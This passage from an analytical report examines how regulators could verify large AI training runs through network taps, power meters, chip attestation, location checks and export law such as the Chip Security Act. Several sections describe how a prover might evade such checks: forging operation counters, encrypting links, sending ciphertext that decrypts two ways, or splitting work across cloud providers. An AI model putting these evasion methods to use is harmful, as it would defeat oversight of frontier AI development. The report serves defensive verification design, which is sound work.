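where *A* is the number of operations that all the prover's chips could do in a year and *H* is the limit on a training run. (The guarantee applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit.) A prover with 100,000 H100s would need about 770 inspections a year for a limit near 10²⁵. If the limit were 1.9 × 10²³, the monthly total for the 72-GPU rack, this would rise to about 40,000. For the eight-GPU server's monthly total, it would exceed 900,000, or nine visits to every chip. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the method could cover the rack but hardly the single server.

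Shavit's plan also requires security features that many older chips lack. The firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

A simpler option would be an operation counter, which would add up the arithmetic as the chip does it, including multiplications whose data never leaves the cache. A 64-bit counter of single operations on an H100 would fill up in about five hours, so it would count in millions instead. More seriously, whoever controls the host computer could forge the total, as with the GPU's existing counters. Even a reliable total would not identify the work, and to measure one training run the verifier would have to know which chips took part. Cankaya expects totals like this to be insufficient against covert AI development.

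Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design is meant to check more complicated rules. It combines an auditable "guarantee processor" with a secure enclosure around the accelerator. The processor checks the work on site, so auditors don't have to see the model. For a rule about past work, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. For a promise about future work, it should also be able to disable the accelerator permanently if somebody breaks in.

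Building the processor into the accelerator chip would give it the best view of the computation and make its signals hard to alter, but it would also take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier AI. The design's target is deployment by 2027, but even if chip makers had started when the proposal came out in April 2025, the change would be complete between early 2029 and early 2033.

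Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider adding the processor to existing machines, for example in the network card. There it could block traffic that breaks a rule, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings. Like a network tap, though, it would miss computation that sends nothing over the network. A firmware update would be even quicker to deploy. It could make a chip stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence, but a prover with physical access might get around it.

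Cankaya prefers external devices, partly because they don't require a chip that rival states both trust. Operators could also add them to machines already in service, and he requires that this be possible within weeks or months. He accepts that taps need other measures to help guard against hidden computation, so he includes memory wipes and physical monitoring.

The case for using the chip is stronger inside one country, where the regulator may already trust the manufacturer. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending the attestation and confidential computing in today's chips to a whole data centre, and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. This scheme could start with existing hardware and would identify the code that runs, which a timing test can't do. But Monfared and colleagues cite practical attacks on both CPU enclaves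 and NVIDIA's confidential computing, some of them cheap. A company that fears prosecution might not risk such an attack, but a state hiding a training run could practise it on its own chips first.

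## Handling encrypted links and securing the cooperation still needed

A tap on an encrypted link copies only ciphertext, scrambled data that looks random to anyone without the key. Most links inside today's AI servers still carry unencrypted data, but the newest servers can encrypt nearly all of them, and operators have good reason to, because encryption also protects models from theft. If they do, the verifier needs someone to hand over the keys, turn off the encryption or vouch for the machine in some other way.

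### What encryption hides

PCIe's encryption feature, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), dates from 2020. The devices at each end of a link share a secret key. The sender generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key and a counter, and combines it with the data in each packet. The receiver generates the same stream to recover the data. The sender also adds a 12-byte tag, calculated from the key and the packets it covers, so the receiver can detect any change.

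An interposer that only copies the signal changes nothing, so the tag still matches and the link keeps working. The interposer can also read the packet headers, because a PCIe switch needs the address to forward a packet, though a later option hides part of the address. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the original data. Researchers have recovered whole neural networks from a PCIe recording. IDE would have hidden the parameters and the kernel code from them, but a verifier could still try to identify the workload from volume and timing.

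IDE can protect either a single link or the whole path from the CPU to the GPU. If it protects single links, a switch on the path decrypts each packet and re-encrypts it for the next link, so the data is unencrypted inside the switch.

CXL's version of IDE for cache and memory messages hides more. These messages travel in fixed-size blocks, and the encryption covers the addresses and message types inside a block as well as the data. An interposer on the link to a CXL memory device could then no longer count accesses to each page. A monitoring card that takes part in the protocol doesn't have this problem, because it is one end of the link and has its own key.

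Confidential computing combines encryption with protected areas inside the chips, called trusted execution environments. On the H100, software in a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on the CPU) encrypts data and commands before they reach the PCIe link, and the GPU decrypts them. The H100's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption with Blackwell, its next generation of GPUs, and says the Vera Rubin NVL72 protects data across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections in a whole rack.

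| Protection | Hidden from a tap | Still visible | Normally on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe IDE | Data in each packet | Packet type, length and timing, and usually the address | No, software has to set up the keys |
| CXL IDE | Data, addresses and message types | Number and timing of blocks | No, software has to set up the keys |
| Confidential computing on the H100 | Data and commands between CPU and GPU | PCIe headers and timing; all NVLink traffic | No, it is an optional mode |
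| Confidential computing on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | The same, plus data on NVLink | Volume and timing | No, it is an optional mode |
| Memory encryption in the CPU | Contents of host memory | Addresses, timing, and often whether the value at an address has changed | Depends on the server's settings |
| Internet encryption (TLS) | Prompts and answers | Network addresses, packet sizes, timing | Yes, on nearly all public services |

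A verifier who taps an ordinary AI data centre today should therefore find unencrypted data on most internal links. According to its installation guide, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs offers attestation for Blackwell and newer chips running outside confidential-computing mode, which suggests that chips are still usually run that way. Traffic between servers in a cluster is usually unencrypted too, although many network cards can encrypt it. But the prover can turn on encryption by changing a few settings, perhaps in the week after the taps arrive, so an agreement should state which links the prover may encrypt.

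### Keys later, or plain data now

The verifier could record ciphertext and demand keys only for the parts it decides to check. A month's keys would take up only about 370 kB if each of the eight GPU links in a DGX H100 used a new 32-byte key every hour in each direction. The tap could publish hashes of the ciphertext, as it would for any other traffic. The prover wouldn't have to store the ciphertext. If it had logged how the data were split into packets, it could reproduce the same bits by encrypting the same data again with the same key and counter.

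However, it may be hard to find anyone who has the keys. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, the GPU and the protected virtual machine exchange keys to set up their encrypted channel. The channel is designed to prevent the operator from reading what passes through it, so a cloud company under a court order may have no keys to hand over. The developer controls the virtual machine and could perhaps log the keys, but might have to modify NVIDIA's driver first. With IDE, the keys may never leave protected parts of the CPU and GPU, in which case the chip makers would have to add a way to export them. Once the devices have deleted a key, nobody can supply it, and the law can only punish the failure to keep it.

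A key from the prover may also fail to reveal what was sent. The decrypted data may be another layer of ciphertext, which the prover claims is a file of random numbers. AES-GCM, the encryption method that IDE and many other systems use, also doesn't tie a message to a single key. Cryptographers have built messages that decrypt without error under two keys, each giving different contents. A prover who writes its own network software could send such messages and later hand over the key that gives the harmless contents. To prevent this, the verifier would have to insist, before recording starts, on an encryption method that ties each message to a single key.

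A simpler option is to require unencrypted data at every tap. Inside the server, this means leaving IDE and confidential computing off. At the edge of the cluster, it means placing the tap behind the equipment that removes the internet encryption, as in the gateway design. The verifier can test this by having the server send a known file and checking that the same bytes reach the tap. It can also try to compress samples of the recording, since text and 16-bit parameters usually compress at least a little and ciphertext doesn't. This would catch encryption left on by mistake, but not a prover who encrypts data inside the application and pads the result to look ordinary.

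Turning off encryption weakens security, because anyone who reaches the cable can copy the model. That includes the cloud company, and a customer may have chosen confidential computing because it doesn't trust that company. A prover may reasonably accept unencrypted data at a few guarded points and refuse it everywhere else. A data centre that already runs without internal encryption would lose almost no security, so it is probably the best place to start.

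### Relying on the chip maker's attestation

If the links have to stay encrypted, the verifier can fall back on statements that the chips sign about themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises the security features of the H100, and NVIDIA describes the checks that it runs on newer GPUs. The process goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses keys into the GPU.
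2. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware with a valid signature.
3. On request, software on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the GPU signs with its own key.
4. The software sends the signed measurements to an online service that NVIDIA runs. The service compares them with reference values from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail.

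A pass means that a genuine NVIDIA GPU has approved firmware and settings. It doesn't identify the model or the training data, or show whether the GPU is busy. To identify the workload, the verifier also needs a statement from the CPU, which can sign a hash of the software that started in the protected virtual machine. Intel's service combines the two by checking the CPU's evidence itself and sending the GPU's to NVIDIA. But the hash is useful only if the verifier has the software that was hashed or trusts a reviewer who has inspected it. This method therefore takes more help from the developer than a tap does. The operator has to enable confidential computing on both chips, and the developer has to run the job inside the protected machine and disclose what is in it.

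The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which designs the chip, creates its keys, decides which firmware is acceptable and runs the service that checks it. For the CPU's evidence, the verifier has to trust Intel or AMD as well. As with monitors inside the chip, a domestic regulator will find trusting these companies easier to accept than a rival state will.

Physical access makes hardware security features easier to break. In 2025, researchers broke the trusted execution features of leading server CPUs with inexpensive equipment attached to the machines' memory. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that the H100's security features were made for clouds with many customers and don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

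Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid a reporting duty will mostly attack the software, so signed firmware may be enough to stop it. A state with a chip-analysis laboratory can open and edit individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them would be implausibly expensive, so against a state it may be enough for tampering to leave traces an inspector can find. This reasoning works for an off-switch, where the attacker has to defeat every chip separately. It is less convincing for attestation, because one extracted key might let the prover sign false reports on any machine. A registry of chips could expose a key that appears in two places at once, but the prover could avoid this by leaving the real chip switched off.

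Ansari, relying on an earlier paper, objects that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support jobs that use several GPUs. This looks out of date, because Intel's service can already attest a batch of GPUs together, though that is still far from attesting a training run on thousands of them.

### The help that each claim needs

Different claims need very different amounts of help from other people.

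| Claim | Site access | Wiring plans | Keys | Stored data | Software for re-execution | Inventory of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server was active | Yes | For power only | No | No | No | No |
| It did at most a given amount of computation | Yes | For power only | No | No | For a tight limit | No |
| It ran training and not inference | Yes | Yes | Not if volume and timing are enough | No | Test runs of known work would help | No |
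| Certain data crossed a link at a certain time | Yes | Yes | If the link is encrypted | Yes | No | No |
| The declared model produced the recorded outputs | Yes | Yes | If the link is encrypted | Yes | Yes | No |
| The server ran nothing else | Yes | Yes | If the link is encrypted | Yes | Yes | No |
| The prover did no forbidden training anywhere | At every site | For every site | If the links are encrypted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

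The claim that a server ran nothing else would still need tests for work that never leaves the chip, even with everything listed in its row. The next table shows who could provide each kind of help. A state can order the other parties to act, so its column lists only what it could supply by itself.

| Help | Developer | Operator | Chip maker | State | Could law compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
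| Site access | Only if it owns the site | Yes | No | Yes, by sending inspectors | Yes, on the state's own territory |
| Wiring plans | Rarely | Yes | For links inside its products | No | Yes, but someone has to compare them with the cables |
| Keys | For software it runs | For network encryption it manages | Perhaps, with new firmware | No | Only keys that somebody has kept |
| Stored data | Yes | If it runs the storage | No | No | Yes, if the duty to keep them starts early enough |
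| Software for re-execution | Yes | Only if it is also the developer | Its own drivers and kernels | No | Yes, probably with protection for trade secrets |
| Inventory of sites | Its own sites | Its own sites | Sales records | In part, from customs data, power records and intelligence | It can compel a declaration, but not a complete one |

For rented servers, the operator's help is enough for the first three claims, at least in a rough form. Only re-execution requires the developer's help.

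US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Ansari cites, is a precedent for putting legal duties on operators. It required developers to report large training runs, and companies that host clusters to report any that had fast networks and exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the episode as proof that such reporting is workable, but concedes that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures it receives.

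Domestic law doesn't help if the state itself is the prover. The state would have to promise access in a treaty, and the other parties could respond to a refusal only by imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty.

### Work that moves to unmonitored machines

An obvious objection is that a prover who wants to break the rules will do it on machines that have no tap. *How to Catch a GPU* centres its taxonomy on this problem, dividing enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored facilities, bringing new chips into those facilities, and finding existing chips that are undeclared. Taps, interposers and power meters mainly help with the first. The paper compares eight published proposals for international agreements and concludes that they too concentrate on the first task.

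According to the paper, the third task is likely to fail first as the agreed limit on computing power falls. In one study it cites, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are thin evidence for an exact cutoff, by the paper's own account, but the physical reasons are plausible. The last column below assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

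| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What distinguishes the site from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and hotels also have | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

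A site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find could pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about a month. The rules under discussion reach much smaller sites. One of the eight proposals would monitor any cluster with the computing power of 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find.

These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. With concealment, *How to Catch a GPU* says hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Sales records give a rough upper limit. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and the paper guesses that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, and the facilities Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips.

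A prover may be able to do without a secret building by splitting a forbidden job among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a small part. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been divided into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. None of the cloud companies would notice unless they shared information. Groups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one such project the machines synchronised only every 38 minutes.

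The objection has a reasonable answer, at least for chips that haven't been made yet. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement starts, and any chips they missed would age without being replaced. But better algorithms would let those chips do more each year, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

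According to the paper, inspectors, cameras, taps, on-chip features and re-execution should together be sufficient for facilities that are already under control, mainly because someone can always cut the power if doubts remain. That is a fair argument about what is physically possible, but somebody has to notice a reason for doubt and then be willing to shut down a data centre worth billions of dollars. The paper doesn't discuss the legal and commercial obstacles to a shutdown, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or how to respond to a violation.

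### Fleet Intelligence

Governments and companies have so far put more effort into tracking where chips are than into checking what they compute. The most prominent example is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA described in 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves to monitor the use and faults of their GPUs. But in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA began to require cloud companies in the region to use it if they wanted official partner status.

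On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to help prevent smuggling, and that NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came as Congress was questioning NVIDIA about chips that may have reached China. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date, no list of chips and no consequence for a company that refuses.

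The operator installs a program with administrator rights on each server. NVIDIA says the program only reads data and can't change the machine's configuration, and it has published the source code so customers can verify this. The program sends readings such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors to a cloud service. It also collects the GPU's signed measurements for the integrity check described above, which runs every day or on demand. GPUs from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, get the monitoring but not the integrity check.

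Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has developed a method of locating chips from network delays. In the methods that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 km away. An operator can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to a third-hand account in Voltgrid News. Confirming that a chip is within 20 miles requires a round trip of no more than a third of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to answer.

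This is cheap, although published estimates differ. Ansari cites a cost of under $1 million over several years for several dozen of these servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year.

A successful check shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware is probably in the right area, but not what the GPU is computing or who is renting it. The utilisation and power readings resemble those researchers have used to recognise training, but they come from software on the operator's own machine, and the GPU signs only the integrity check.

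Fleet Intelligence also can't find a GPU that isn't running its software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the software can't identify smuggled chips by itself and sends no data directly to NVIDIA. The readings do go to a service that NVIDIA runs, so the company has presumably limited its own access to them. The same newspaper describes servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, that their manufacturer had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. If those servers had been running Fleet Intelligence, whoever took them could have removed it. An auditor would then have learned that some GPUs had stopped reporting, which is a good reason for an inspection, but not where they had gone.

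NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a total that includes chips from other makers.

The requirement shows that a chip maker can obtain cooperation without a new law by making it a condition of doing business. A sales executive at one NVIDIA partner told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs. Exporters now need a US licence to ship advanced chips there, as they do for Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A chip maker could in principle demand access for a power meter or a network tap in the same way, but customers would probably resist much more strongly.

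### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn part of this into law. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 gave the US Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Industry groups called the requirement burdensome and asked for a feasibility study first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

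Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. This version of the bill requires exported chips to have either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", which may prove looser than the original requirement. Published accounts of the bill mention no requirement to record what a chip computes.

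### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 governance mechanisms by how soon somebody could use them. Some appear more than once because their easy and hard versions have different ratings.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records; workload classification with a cooperative operator; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off customers; export controls; legal reporting thresholds |
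| Near-term (engineering but no basic research) | Workload classification that resists disguise; identity checks on customers; software-based location checks; a chip registry; attestation with today's commercial chips; external limits on networking; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Operation counters on the chip; attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG; attestation that resists a state; off-switches and remote disabling; licences that the hardware enforces |
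| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

None of the 20 is a network tap or an interposer. Power monitoring is the only external sensor on the list, and Ansari considers it ready only for coarse detection. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so they describe what people have documented, not what anyone has tested against an opponent. At least one rating is already slightly out of date. Ansari writes that nobody has systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, but Rahman and Tajdari have done so with the GPU's own counters.

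Physical inspection gets the top rating, so site access, the most basic help in the tables above, is available as soon as somebody grants it. The mechanisms that would reduce the need for it are mostly in the third row. For operation counters, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips have them. Starting from April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari worries that by then chip production may have spread to more countries, and the few companies that governments can pressure today may no longer be the only suppliers.
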